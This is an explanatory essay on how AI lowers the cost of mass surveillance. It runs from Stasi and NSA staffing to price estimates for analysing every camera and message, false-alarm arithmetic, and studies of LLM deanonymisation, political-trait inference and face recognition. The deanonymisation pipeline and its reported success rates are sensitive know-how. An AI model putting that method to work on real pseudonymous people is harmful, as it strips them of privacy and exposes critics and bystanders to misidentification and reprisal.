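# AI and the surveillance state: effects on human autonomy and usefulness, and the proposed limits

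## What surveillance is and why it used to need so many people

Surveillance is the systematic monitoring of people to learn about them and, usually, to influence what they do. Governments use it to find criminals, spies and terrorists, to police borders and, in many countries, to suppress opposition. Companies use it to sell advertising, detect fraud and supervise their staff. Until recently, its scale depended heavily on how many people a government or company could pay or persuade to watch others. Artificial intelligence (AI) reduces that dependence because software can now read messages, transcribe calls and describe what a camera records.

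### Terms

Mass surveillance means monitoring all or much of a population without suspecting anyone in particular, while targeted surveillance means monitoring particular people for a stated reason. One organisation can do both. The East German secret police inspected mail regardless of the address, but its telephone taps always targeted particular people or numbers, according to a reader on the subject from the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archives.

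Metadata is data about a communication or a movement, such as who was involved, when and where. Content is the words or pictures themselves. Collecting metadata is sometimes less intrusive than collecting content, but it can still reveal a lot. If a record shows that someone rang a cancer clinic three times in a week and then a lawyer who drafts wills, it strongly suggests that the caller is seriously ill, even without a word of what was said.

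Commercially available information is personal data, such as phone locations, that anyone can buy from data brokers. A government that buys this data does not need to intercept it.

"Surveillance state" has no agreed threshold and is better treated as a matter of degree. States differ in how much of the population they monitor, how far the law restrains the monitoring, and whether the authorities use it against dissent. East Germany was at the far end on all three. Its mass inspection of mail generally broke its own laws, but the criminal provision on postal secrecy covered only postal workers, so secret policemen could not violate it. They also used *Zersetzung* ("decomposition") against opponents, secretly ruining their reputations, careers and friendships. The United States after 2001 is a more mixed case because its coverage is enormous, but courts, elections and statutes restrain what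 officials may do with the results.

### Five stages

Surveillance has five stages: collection, storage, analysis, decision and action. In East Germany, secret police officers in postal uniforms collected information by filtering all letters in concealed rooms at the country's 15 sorting offices, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi files. Other officers stored it by copying or microfilming the letters that seemed relevant and entering the findings in card indexes. Analysis meant reading the letter, testing it for secret writing and working out whether it mattered. Someone more senior then decided what action to take, which might be confiscating the letter, arresting someone or doing nothing. The officers aimed to have the letter back in the post within twelve hours.

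The officers had machines to X-ray mail, steam envelopes open and reseal them with glue and pressure, but no machine could read and understand a letter. The mail department had slightly more than 500 staff in Berlin and three times as many in the regions. In total, roughly 2,000 people monitored one channel of communication in a small country.

The later stages need far fewer people and can be rushed. In January 2004 a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications, wrote that the planning cycle for dropping a bomb in Iraq had shrunk from a day to minutes, with "less and less review". Some of those bombings relied on intercepted signals alone. The Intercept published the remark in *Drowning in Information* (2016), along with other articles from the agency's internal newsletter.

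### The Stasi

The Stasi, or Ministry for State Security, was East Germany's secret police and answered to the leadership of the ruling communist party. According to the Bundesarchiv's *Begleittexte zum Foliensatz*, a set of teaching texts, it had about 2,700 full-time staff in 1950 and about 91,000 in October 1989, and around 180,000 informants in 1989. Deutsche Welle's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives a higher figure of 189,000 informants, from the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, in a population of 16 million. By these figures, East Germany had about one full-time Stasi employee for every 176 people and one informant for every 85 to 89.

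| Group in 1989 | Number | Residents for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 91,000 | about 176 |
| Full-time staff in secret police or intelligence work | about 61,000 | about 260 |
| Informants | 180,000 to 189,000 | 85 to 89 |
| Staff and informants together | 271,000 to 280,000 | 57 to 59 |

The staff figure is reliable because almost all the personnel statistics survive. The informant figure is an estimate, because national totals exist for only four years in the 1980s and historians extrapolate the rest from regional records. The BStU, the agency that formerly kept the files, dated the figure of 189,000 to 1988, which may explain part of the gap. Not everyone in the table watched East Germans. About 10,000 of the staff worked on foreign espionage, and the second row is based on an estimate that a third of the staff did administrative, technical, medical or other support work.

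Outsiders knew little of this at the time. Western publications in the 1980s, relying on their own intelligence services, put the Stasi's full-time staff at about 25,000, according to Jens Gieseke's volume of the Bundesarchiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*. The actual number was more than three times as high.

About 71 per cent of the Stasi's informants monitored some area of society, 19 per cent provided logistics and cover for secret meetings, and only 3 per cent worked directly on people it suspected of hostile activity. So this was largely mass surveillance, done manually. Each informant met a supervising officer every few weeks to hand over reports and receive new tasks, and often talked through personal worries as well. At one meeting every four weeks, 180,000 informants would have required officers to attend more than two million meetings a year.

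The need for people limited how much the Stasi could watch. According to a Stasi-Mediathek commentary on the files, the central department responsible for churches, culture and the political opposition had 461 staff in autumn 1989. More than 200 of them ran informants. The department had somewhat more than 1,500 informants, or about seven for each officer who ran them. Including the regional offices, fewer than 1,500 full-time staff covered this field for all of East Germany.

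On a strict count, the largest group of people in the Stasi's system, the informants (about five in six of them men), belonged to the collection stage. But they also did a good deal of the analysis, because they had to notice that a remark was odd, remember it and judge that it was worth reporting before an officer wrote anything down. Collection and interpretation became separate only later, when machines could record things that nobody had listened to.

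Despite all this effort, the Stasi misread the event that ended it. Its analysts knew in 1989 that discontent was growing, but Walter Süß writes in the Bundesarchiv reader that they regarded the civil rights movement as marginal and under control. The leadership believed the West was steering the movement and wanted gradual change, not a revolution. On 9 October about 70,000 people demonstrated in Leipzig, and the authorities did not dare to use force. When the Berlin Wall fell a month later, most Stasi officers were as surprised as everyone else.

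It is hard to blame this on a lack of reports. That November, Erich Mielke, the minister in charge, complained to parliament that the party leadership had not always heeded his ministry's reports, and Daniela Münkel, who has edited them, says the leadership largely ignored them. In 1957 the party leader Walter Ulbricht had been so angry at reports on the public mood that the ministry cut them back sharply. More readers, or faster ones, might have found more dissidents, but it is not clear that they would have corrected a mistaken theory of what dissidents could do or made an old and stubborn leadership listen.

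### Automatic collection, scarce interpretation

Digital communications removed most of the labour from collection. *25 Years of Mass Surveillance is Enough* (Cohn and Schneier, 2026) describes how, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government moved from individual wiretaps to tapping the internet's main cables and collecting telephone records in bulk. The public learned the extent of this in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's classified documents. The intelligence historian Matthew Aid, quoted in the Star Tribune's *Documents portray an insatiable, unstoppable NSA*, said the hostile questions the agency then faced from all sides were unprecedented.

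The same documents are an unusually good record of the NSA's limits. By early 2004 one of its databases held more than 85 billion metadata records of calls and online activity, and it was growing by 125 million a day. At that rate, the database held less than two years of collection. The agency planned to take in 205 million records a day and keep ten years' worth, or about 750 billion.

Metadata suits computers because its format is regular. The NSA used it for what it called information chaining. An analyst starts from a known number, and the software lists every number in contact with it, then every number in contact with those. This produces a map of relationships without anyone listening to a call. If each phone has a hundred contacts, two steps reach up to 10,000 phones. The newsletter credited chaining with helping to capture two senior al-Qaeda operatives, and one tool with turning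 up six new "terrorist-related numbers". These are success stories the agency wrote for its own staff, but the method plainly worked sometimes.

Understanding the content of communications took skilled linguists. In 2004 only half of the NSA's more than 2,300 "language missions" had qualified staff. The work required people who could follow unscripted talk and understand what speakers implied. Military linguists made up most of the workforce, and only a quarter of them had reached that level. The agency planned to spend about $80 million a year on training for five years. It had also broken into more foreign networks than it could monitor, and a division chief admitted that it had too few analysts.

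The NSA could buy more storage for the data it collected, but the attention needed to analyse it was harder to buy. By 2006 the agency was collecting more than its facilities at Fort Meade could handle, The Intercept reported in a later review of the newsletters, and it went on to build an enormous data centre in the Utah desert. In 2010 an analyst wrote, "We are drowning in information. And yet we know nothing." The next year a deputy director expected a terabyte of data to be arriving every second by the end of the year and said that existing processes could not cope with it. In a training presentation, GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, said that an analyst with three leads, one of them interesting, may have time to follow it up, while an analyst with three hundred leads, ten of them interesting, probably gets little use from them.

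These passages come from about a dozen documents that The Intercept (2015) chose for this theme, so they are not a fair sample of opinion inside the agency. Some of the documents say the agency was adapting well. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, defended bulk collection on the ground that "you need the haystack to find the needle", and he was partly right, because a record that seems worthless today may matter once a name comes up. Snowden replied that the men behind recent attacks in France, Canada and Australia had already been under surveillance and nobody had singled them out. That is consistent with a shortage of analysts, though the right name is also easier to pick out after an attack. The documents do show that people inside the agency, who broadly believed in its mission, thought it lacked understanding rather than information.

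More computing did not seem to reduce the need for people. *The SIGINT Philosopher* (2011), an internal NSA column, observed that automation had tended to demand more from human analysts, although people had expected it to relieve them. The software of the time could find, sort and count, so it produced more items for a person to look at. The NSA's *Dealing with a "Tsunami" of Intercept* (2006) had discussed language technology as an aid to bulk collection, but tools that could take over the reading came much later.

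The military had the same problem with drone imagery. The American drone fleet grew from about 200 before the 2001 attacks to more than 6,000, and Aid told Michigan Public (2012) that there were too few analysts to sift what the drones recorded. Small Wars Journal's *Drowning In Data* (2026) still describes a constrained intelligence workforce that cannot keep up with collection, and it counts AI-enabled analytics among the causes of the overload. Agencies have evidently acquired AI tools without reorganising around them.

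### The tools that can interpret

Several kinds of AI now do parts of the work that the NSA lacked the staff to do. Face recognition software turns a face in a picture into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces on file. Transcription software turns recorded speech into searchable text. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, can translate, summarise and sort documents and answer questions about them. Image models can describe a scene, or pick out a number plate or a page of handwriting. Agents are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that carry out a task over many steps. An agent might search a database, follow up what it finds and write a report, which is close to the job of the analyst with three hundred leads.

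Language models process text and images in units called tokens, and developers charge by the token. An English word is a little over one token, so a 300-word letter is somewhat under 400 tokens. The price of using a model to read a population's mail can therefore be estimated, and it is now low.

Who controls the model also matters. Many of the strongest models run only on their developers' computers, and a developer can refuse a customer. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers that training produces, and run the model themselves. A police force can use such a model on its own machines without any company's permission.

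### Freedom and leverage

Using AI to interpret surveillance data with few people raises two questions that are easily confused. One is how knowing or suspecting that they are being watched affects people's freedom. They may keep quiet or stay at home even when the law allows them to speak or march. Some philosophers hold that living under a power that could interfere at will is a loss of freedom, even if it never interferes.

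The other concerns leverage, meaning the power people have over rulers and employers who need their labour, taxes, military service or consent. A closely watched engineer whom nobody can replace still has a good deal of leverage, while an unwatched worker whose job a machine does more cheaply may have very little. The Stasi's own officers had leverage over it, because it could not run without tens of thousands of them willing to turn up and obey. When angry citizens occupied its offices around the country in early December 1989, the officers inside put up no violent resistance. Süß writes that most of them no longer saw any point in it.

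## How AI makes it cheap to analyse everyone's data

### Surveillance and spying

In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguished surveillance from spying, which helps explain how the NSA could collect so much data and understand so little of it. A private detective hired for surveillance would report where you went, whom you talked to and what you bought, while one hired to spy would bug your home, tap your phone and report what you said. The internet automated surveillance, but spying still required a person to listen.

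Schneier uses "surveillance" more narrowly than most people do. He calls mass monitoring "surveillance" when it deals mainly with metadata and "spying" when it deals with content.

Some governments have had the content of people's calls for years. Under a programme called SOMALGET, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. Listening to them all would have taken as many hours as the callers spent talking. The usual shortcut was to search for particular words, which misses anyone who uses different ones. Schneier notes that Chinese social media users easily got round censorship that worked this way.

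Language models make it possible to search messages by meaning. One common method turns each message into a long list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software does the same with an analyst's question, finds the messages closest to it and passes them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Just Security points out that if an analyst asks who is organising a protest, the model can pick out someone whose messages never contain the word "protest".

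Schneier expected AI to answer questions that no keyword search could. An analyst could ask how talk about a topic had changed over a month, or whether anyone had told a suspect to do what he did. To map a secret organisation, software could look for someone who gives similar instructions to several people, then for whoever receives those instructions from them. Because the data is already stored, the same analysis can cover past conversations, including those of people who interested nobody at the time. Schneier admitted that the tools miss important things and get others wrong, but he argued that human analysts do too, and that software, unlike them, can be copied a million times.

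### Every camera in America

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, estimated the cost of doing this with pictures in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). He argues that American agencies can already get a great deal of data without a warrant and have lacked only the manpower to go through it. His estimate assumes 100 million security cameras in the United States and a model that looks at one frame from each of them every ten seconds. He allows 1,000 tokens a frame and 10 cents per million tokens, the price of a decent open-weight model. One frame every ten seconds is 8,640 frames a day, so the sum is:

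100 million cameras × 8,640 frames × 365 days × 1,000 tokens ≈ 315 quadrillion tokens a year

At 10 cents per million tokens, that costs $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to $30 billion. It is about $315 per camera.

The figure of 1,000 tokens is realistic. *Vision*, a developer guide from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives a maximum of 1,024 tokens per image. It also describes a cheaper setting that shrinks the image to 512 by 512 pixels. If the number of tokens is proportional to the image's area, a shrunken frame would need only about 180, which would cut the bill by more than four-fifths but blur distant faces.

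The ten-second interval is more doubtful. Someone walking at a normal pace covers about 14 metres between frames, so the frames would often show who was in a street but not what they did there. Analysing ordinary video at 30 frames a second would cost 300 times as much, or more than $9 trillion a year. A sensible system would fall somewhere in between, since a simple motion detector can discard hours of footage of an empty car park. Patel's estimate also covers only describing people, and identifying them by name (deanonymisation) is a separate task.

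*Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) puts the cost much higher. It priced analysing a month of video from 100 cameras, roughly the number a small town might have, and concluded that running such models at large scale was infeasible for most organisations. On Patel's assumptions, the same analysis would cost about $2,600. The gap probably comes from different assumptions about how capable a model the job needs and how many frames it must process. For its estimate of the cost of running a model on rented computers, the paper assumed a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which was expensive to run.

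The price per token has barely moved since Patel wrote in March 2026. OpenRouter's price page *Gemma 4 26B A4B* lists 15 companies that host this open-weight Google model, which can read images and video. They charge between 4 and 15 cents per million input tokens, and the middle price is 10 cents, the same as Patel's figure. At those prices, analysing the footage from his cameras would cost between $13 billion and $47 billion a year. Patel also left out the cost of the model's output. A 50-token note on every frame, at the middle output price of 30 cents per million tokens, would add about $5 billion a year.

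A stronger model costs more. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) released in September with open weights and built-in vision, costs 15 cents per million fresh input tokens off-peak and double that at peak (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). At those prices, the bill would be $47 billion to $95 billion. But the same 10 or 15 cents now buys a more capable model than before. According to DeepSeek, the new model beat V4-Pro, the company's previous flagship, on both performance and cost in tests by several parties.

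Patel assumed that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year, which would cut his $30 billion to $300 million in two years. The best recent estimate suggests this was slightly cautious. The research group Epoch AI worked out the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests at different dates, and Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the fall at 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75 per cent fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

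It is less clear whether the cost of watching cameras will fall at the same rate. The five tests cover mathematics, science and games of skill, and none involves watching street footage. The price of reaching a given score also falls more slowly with time, by 75-fold a year when models first reach it but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The ability to describe an ordinary photograph is no longer new, so the slower rate may be the better guide. At 4.7-fold a year, watching Patel's cameras would still cost about $1.4 billion after two years, against less than $200 million at 13-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that earlier estimates of the fall ranged from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. It is fairly certain that the cost will keep falling, but any date for when watching every camera will cost a particular sum is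 a guess.

### Every message

AI can analyse a whole population's text messages cheaply. If 330 million people each sent 100 messages a day, averaging 30 tokens each, they would produce 990 billion tokens a day. At 10 cents per million tokens, a model could process all of them for about $99,000 a day, or $36 million a year. In 2004 the NSA planned to spend more than twice that each year just on training linguists.

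| Price per million input tokens | Every camera, per year | Every message, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cents (cheapest host of Gemma 4 26B) | $12.6 billion | $40,000 |
| 10 cents (Patel's figure and Gemma's middle price) | $31.5 billion | $99,000 |
| 15 cents (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak) | $47.3 billion | $149,000 |
| 30 cents (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, peak) | $94.6 billion | $297,000 |

Reading each message only once would miss a lot, because a message like "bring it tomorrow" can't be understood without the conversation around it. Rereading each person's previous month of messages along with every new day's would raise the bill about thirtyfold, to $1.1 billion a year at 10 cents. Discounts for text that a model has recently processed could reduce that. DeepSeek, for example, charges a fiftieth of its normal price for such text.

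Speech costs more to analyse than text because software has to transcribe it first. *Pricing*, from the French developer Mistral AI, lists transcription at $0.003 a minute. If everyone in the country spent ten minutes a day on the phone with someone else in the country, there would be 1.65 billion minutes of calls a day. Transcribing them would cost about $5 million a day, or $1.8 billion a year. Having AI read the transcripts would add only around $33,000 a day.

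### What the sums leave out

Both estimates assume that the government already has the data. For cameras, this is a large assumption. The research firm IHS Markit counted 70 million surveillance cameras in the United States in 2018, and CBS News reported that businesses, not necessarily the government, were doing the watching. An agency would have to buy, demand or hack access to systems belonging to a vast number of owners, and some cameras store their footage only locally. Far fewer companies carry people's messages, but many messages are encrypted so that these companies cannot read them.

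Sending and storing the pictures costs money too. If each frame takes up 100 kilobytes, Patel's cameras would send about a terabyte every second, the same rate that worried the NSA in 2011. A day's text messages would take up only about five terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) notes that the cost of storing a byte has fallen steeply over recent decades. AI also reduces the need for storage, because an agency can replace each frame with a short description. A 200-byte description takes up a five-hundredth of the space.

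The supply of chips is a harder limit for video. In May 2026 Google's models were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Patel's cameras would need about 26 quadrillion, or eight times as many. A customer that large would have to pay more than the list price, because competing with everyone else for chips would push the price up. The comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty, since a small model needs much less computing per token than the large ones that do part of Google's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that pace it would grow eightfold in about 16 months. The text messages would need about 1 per cent of Google's monthly total, so the supply of chips hardly limits their analysis.

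### False alarms

The calculations also leave out the work people must do to check the model's results and act on them. The amount of work depends on the error rate and on how rare the people being sought are.

Suppose 1 person in 100,000 is plotting an attack. In a population of 330 million, that is 3,300 people. A system that catches 99 per cent of them will flag 3,267 and miss 33. Suppose it also wrongly flags just 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Everyone else is nearly 330 million people, so it raises about 330,000 false alarms, and only about 1 flag in 100 is right. The general formula is:

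share of flags that are right = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is the proportion of the population who are plotters, here 0.00001. Because it is so small, improving the hit rate from 99 to 100 per cent barely changes the share of flags that are right. To get even half its flags right, the system would have to cut its false alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000.

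Counting only one pass over the population also understates how many people the system would wrongly flag. If it judged everyone each day and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about 30 per cent of the population at least once in a year. In practice, mistakes would cluster on the same people, such as crime novelists or teenagers with a dark sense of humour, so the share would be lower, but those people would be flagged repeatedly.

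AI makes it cheap to test the flagged people a second time. If a second system were just as accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, it would leave 3,234 plotters and about 330 innocent people, so about nine in ten flags would be right. But independent errors are hard to get, because two models that read the same joke about a bomb may well misunderstand it in the same way. Evidence of a different kind, such as a purchase of explosives, helps much more, but many plots leave no such evidence until late.

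Nobody knows the real error rates of models that predict who will carry out an attack. If a model flags a man who never attacks anyone, it may have been wrong, or something may have changed his mind. If it fails to flag a man who does attack, it may have missed a sign, or there may have been none. Just Security argues that agencies therefore have no complete record of the truth to check these predictions against. It adds that language models sometimes invent facts and can give different answers to the same question.

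Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, limits how much human review helps. It can lead an official to act on a wrong flag or overlook someone the machine did not flag. Just Security suggests that intelligence analysts may be prone to it because language models write in a confident, reasoned tone even when the evidence is weak. Even if reviewers cleared nine in ten of the false alarms and kept every real plotter, about 33,000 innocent people would remain on the list, and only 9 per cent of the names would be real plotters. Reviewers may also clear a real plotter by mistake, because an official who has just seen a hundred harmless people may stop looking carefully at the next one.

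### Who can live with the errors

A police force that has to justify each search or arrest could not do so with a list on which 99 names in 100 are wrong. It could still use the list as a starting point for discreet checks. Spending one working day on each name would occupy about 1,500 investigators for a year, which a large country could afford. But a day is rarely enough to establish that someone is not plotting anything, and the checks would intrude almost entirely on people who had done nothing.

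A government that only wants to intimidate has less reason to care about flagging innocent people, because questioning an innocent person can still intimidate the friends and colleagues who hear about it. It is also usually looking for something much more common than terrorism. If 1 person in 20 privately criticises the government, the same system would correctly flag about 16.3 million critics and wrongly flag about 314,000 other people, so 98 per cent of its flags would be right. The technology is therefore far better suited to finding ordinary dissent than the rare plots that governments usually cite to justify mass surveillance.

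Even so, errors do such a government some harm. If it punishes people more or less at random, keeping quiet no longer protects anyone, so people have less reason to do it. To avoid that, the government must make critics clearly more likely than others to be punished, which requires much less accuracy than a fair court would demand.

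## How AI identifies people and infers what they believe

To punish critics more often than other people, a government has to know who they are and what they think. Many critics write under pseudonyms, and many other people never post about their political views. Both groups have relied on practical obscurity, which protects people when finding or linking facts about them is possible but takes too much time or money. A patient investigator could always have read ten years of someone's forum posts and worked out a name from mentions of a former employer, a rare breed of dog and a local bus route, but very few people were worth that much trouble.

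Deanonymisation means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous record to a real person. Two measures of how well a method works are precision, the share of its proposed matches that are correct, and recall, the share of the people sought who are correctly identified. There is a trade-off between them, because accepting only matches backed by overwhelming evidence produces few errors but misses most people.

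### From film ratings to ordinary prose

Removing names from records has never hidden people very well, as Lermen, Swanson and colleagues recall in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed in 2000 that ZIP code, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans. Anyone with a named list containing the same three facts could therefore put names back on "anonymous" medical records. In one set of mobile phone location data, four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95 per cent of people.

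Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov did something similar with film ratings that Netflix had published without names. They compared these with ratings people had posted publicly on the film site IMDb. Their method gave more weight to obscure films and accepted a match only if one candidate stood out clearly from the rest.

Such methods needed data in neat columns and an expert to design the matching rule. AI agents can now do without the expert. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reran the Netflix attack on pools of 1,000 users. They gave agents a few of each target's ratings, with some of the stars and dates slightly altered, and told them to find the matching record. With only two ratings, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right person 79.2 per cent of the time, against 56.0 to 60.2 per cent for the original method. An agent using Anthropic's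 Claude 4.5 did worse than the original method, at 53.3 per cent. With eight ratings, all of them found the right person at least 97 per cent of the time.

The same researchers also tested unstructured data, using search histories that AOL had released without users' names in 2006. They picked 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. An AI agent with web access named 10 people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Naming the person behind a history also links them to any searches in it about illness, debt or divorce.

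### Naming the authors of online posts

Lermen and colleagues tested deanonymisation from ordinary prose on a larger scale. They began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent to search the web and work out who each person was. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. It therefore identified 67 per cent of the users, and 90 per cent of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so trying to identify the owners of a million accounts would cost $1 million to $4 million.

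To find out which steps mattered, the researchers also built a method with four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model picks out whatever might help to identify the author of some posts, such as a job, a city, an interest or a habit of style.
2. **Search.** Software turns these details into numbers, as in searching by meaning, and finds the most similar profiles in a large collection.
3. **Reason.** A language model studies the shortlist and chooses the best match, or none.
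4. **Calibrate.** The method scores its confidence in each match, so that whoever runs it can discard the doubtful ones.

One task was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99 per cent precision, an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1 per cent of the matching accounts, and the new method found 45.1 per cent. Searching alone found 4.4 per cent, so most of the gain came from using a model to reason about the shortlist the search produced.

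The gain was much smaller when the researchers tried the harder task of linking people's comments in Reddit's main film community to their comments in more specialised ones, using only their opinions of films. Recall at 99 per cent precision rose from zero to 2.8 per cent. Recall depended heavily on how much people had written, so a pseudonym protects its owner less the more they use it. At 90 per cent precision, the method found 3.1 per cent of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

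The researchers also tested the agent on real anonymised data. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with some identifying details removed. Of the 33 who discussed their past research, the agent identified nine correctly and two incorrectly, in the researchers' own judgement. They had no confirmed identities to check against.

Lermen and colleagues warn that their Hacker News subjects were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users, because people who once linked to their own LinkedIn profiles were probably not trying hard to hide. They accept that their recall may therefore be too high, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be about the same for other people. They also calculate that if only 1 account in 10,000 had any match to find, the method would still find about 9 per cent of identifiable people at 90 per cent precision. This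 estimate is much less certain, because it would require no more than about one wrong guess per million accounts without a match, and they tested only 5,000 such accounts.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews using facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and the best models identified the person in 47 to 48 per cent of them. In 1,250 real interviews published by Anthropic, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. The first figure is close to an upper limit because everyone in that test had a public web page, while the second is closer to a lower limit because the researchers used a smaller model and counted only matches they could verify.

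The main obstacle was finding the right page. Once a search had brought up the right person, the models identified them 91 per cent of the time. Having little personal information online therefore protects people, though few with a professional career have that option. Three of the models also named 15 to 28 per cent of the interviewees without searching, from what they had learned in training.

Mistakes can hurt people who had nothing to do with the original text. When the right person appeared in the search results but a model failed to choose them, it named a specific wrong person in 82 per cent of cases. For the six strongest set-ups, keeping only answers the model marked as high confidence raised precision to between 89 and 97 per cent. This filter makes the method more dangerous to the people being sought and somewhat safer for bystanders.

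### Guessing what people have not said

Many accounts already carry their owners' names, and AI can be used to infer what those people are like. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to infer traits from the comment histories of 208 real Reddit users. It got sex right 88.5 per cent of the time and age 80.8 per cent of the time, counting any range that contained the true age. On invented profiles, it inferred eight traits, including income and location, with 86.7 per cent accuracy. The posts it cited as evidence typically made up about 3 per cent of a person's history. The researchers compared their program with rival programs but not with simple guessing, so it is unclear how much reading the posts improved accuracy.

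Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a more sensitive trait, party affiliation, in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, and did compare their results with chance. They asked models to infer from non-political posts whether Americans were Republicans or Democrats. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall; random guessing would score about 0.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.80 on non-political Reddit comments, almost as high as its 0.83 on political ones. Some of the clues were cultural, such as mentions of Tesla or Taylor Swift. The best results came from using only the texts about which the model was most confident and ignoring the rest, which was most of what a person wrote.

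AI can also learn about people who write nothing. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) gave a model the adverts that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers. Advertising systems learn who responds to what, so the adverts reveal something about the person who sees them.

| What the model saw | Trait | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-political Reddit comments (Lee and colleagues) | Party, two choices | F1 of 0.80 | 0.50 |
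| Non-political arguments on Debate.org (Lee and colleagues) | Party, two choices | F1 of 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Facebook adverts (Chen and colleagues) | Sex | 76% | 50% |
| Facebook adverts | Age, seven brackets | 41% | 21% |
| Facebook adverts | Party, five choices | 42% | 20% |
| Facebook adverts | Income, 12 brackets | 9% | 9% |

For the adverts, the baseline is the better of two ways of guessing from national statistics. It probably makes the model look better at guessing party than it is. The volunteers were politically very unlike the country, since guessing its most popular choice would have been right for only 3 per cent of them. A model given only information about what sort of person volunteers for research might have scored well above 20 per cent. The adverts revealed almost nothing about exact income, and people guessed it no better than the model did. When six people judged 100 short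 browsing sessions, they guessed party correctly 25 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for the best model.

Older research suggests treating the political results with caution. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, found that methods with reported accuracy above 90 per cent, measured on politicians and people who announced their party in their profiles, were barely 65 per cent accurate on ordinary users. Always guessing "Democrat" would have been right for 60 per cent of the ordinary users in the test. Language models are far better than the software of 2013, but Lee and colleagues also tested only people who had declared a party or were popular in a partisan community, so their 0.80 may not apply to people who rarely think about politics.

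### Beliefs without an answer key

It is easier to check whether an AI has identified the right person than whether it has guessed their beliefs correctly. An account has an owner, and evidence such as a phone number or a login record may show who it is. There is often no comparable fact about what someone believes, because many people have no settled view, agree with each side about different things, or change their minds. A model that must choose between two parties will still assign these people to one. Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 ordinary users but could label the politics of only 262 well enough to use.

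Models sometimes infer people's traits from very little evidence. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, asked models to guess people's traits from their usernames on X. The models answered even for suspended accounts, where they could see only a name and a profile picture. Among 1,384 people who had described themselves in a survey, the models were least accurate at guessing politics.

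If a model wrongly labels a man disloyal, his denial proves little, since a disloyal man would deny it too. A man wrongly accused of writing a post, by contrast, may be able to show that he didn't write it.

### Faces, gaits, vehicles and voices

Face recognition can identify even people who post nothing online. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the main official tests. In one type of test, software searches for a face among millions on file. According to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), one of the best algorithms, from the Japanese company NEC, missed 0.15 per cent of the people it should have found. The technology is still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French developer, announced top results in the latest round in August. According to the company's statement, carried by the trade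 site asmag, these included a search of 12 million identities, and its errors in matching visa and border photos had fallen by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry.

These results are for good photographs. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes its main collection as "reasonably well controlled live photos". A street camera often films from above, capturing people who are moving, badly lit, wearing hats and not posing. Its miss rate will usually be higher than the official figure, by an amount that varies from street to street.

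A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts. NIST (2021) defines its miss and false alarm rates as functions of the number of people on file and the threshold, which is how similar two faces must be to count as a match. Suppose that software wrongly matches two different people once in 10 million comparisons, and that 50,000 people walk past a camera in a day. With 1,000 people on the watchlist, the software would make 50 million comparisons and raise about five false alerts. With a million people on the list, it would raise about 5,000. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts, but the system then misses more of the people it is meant to find.

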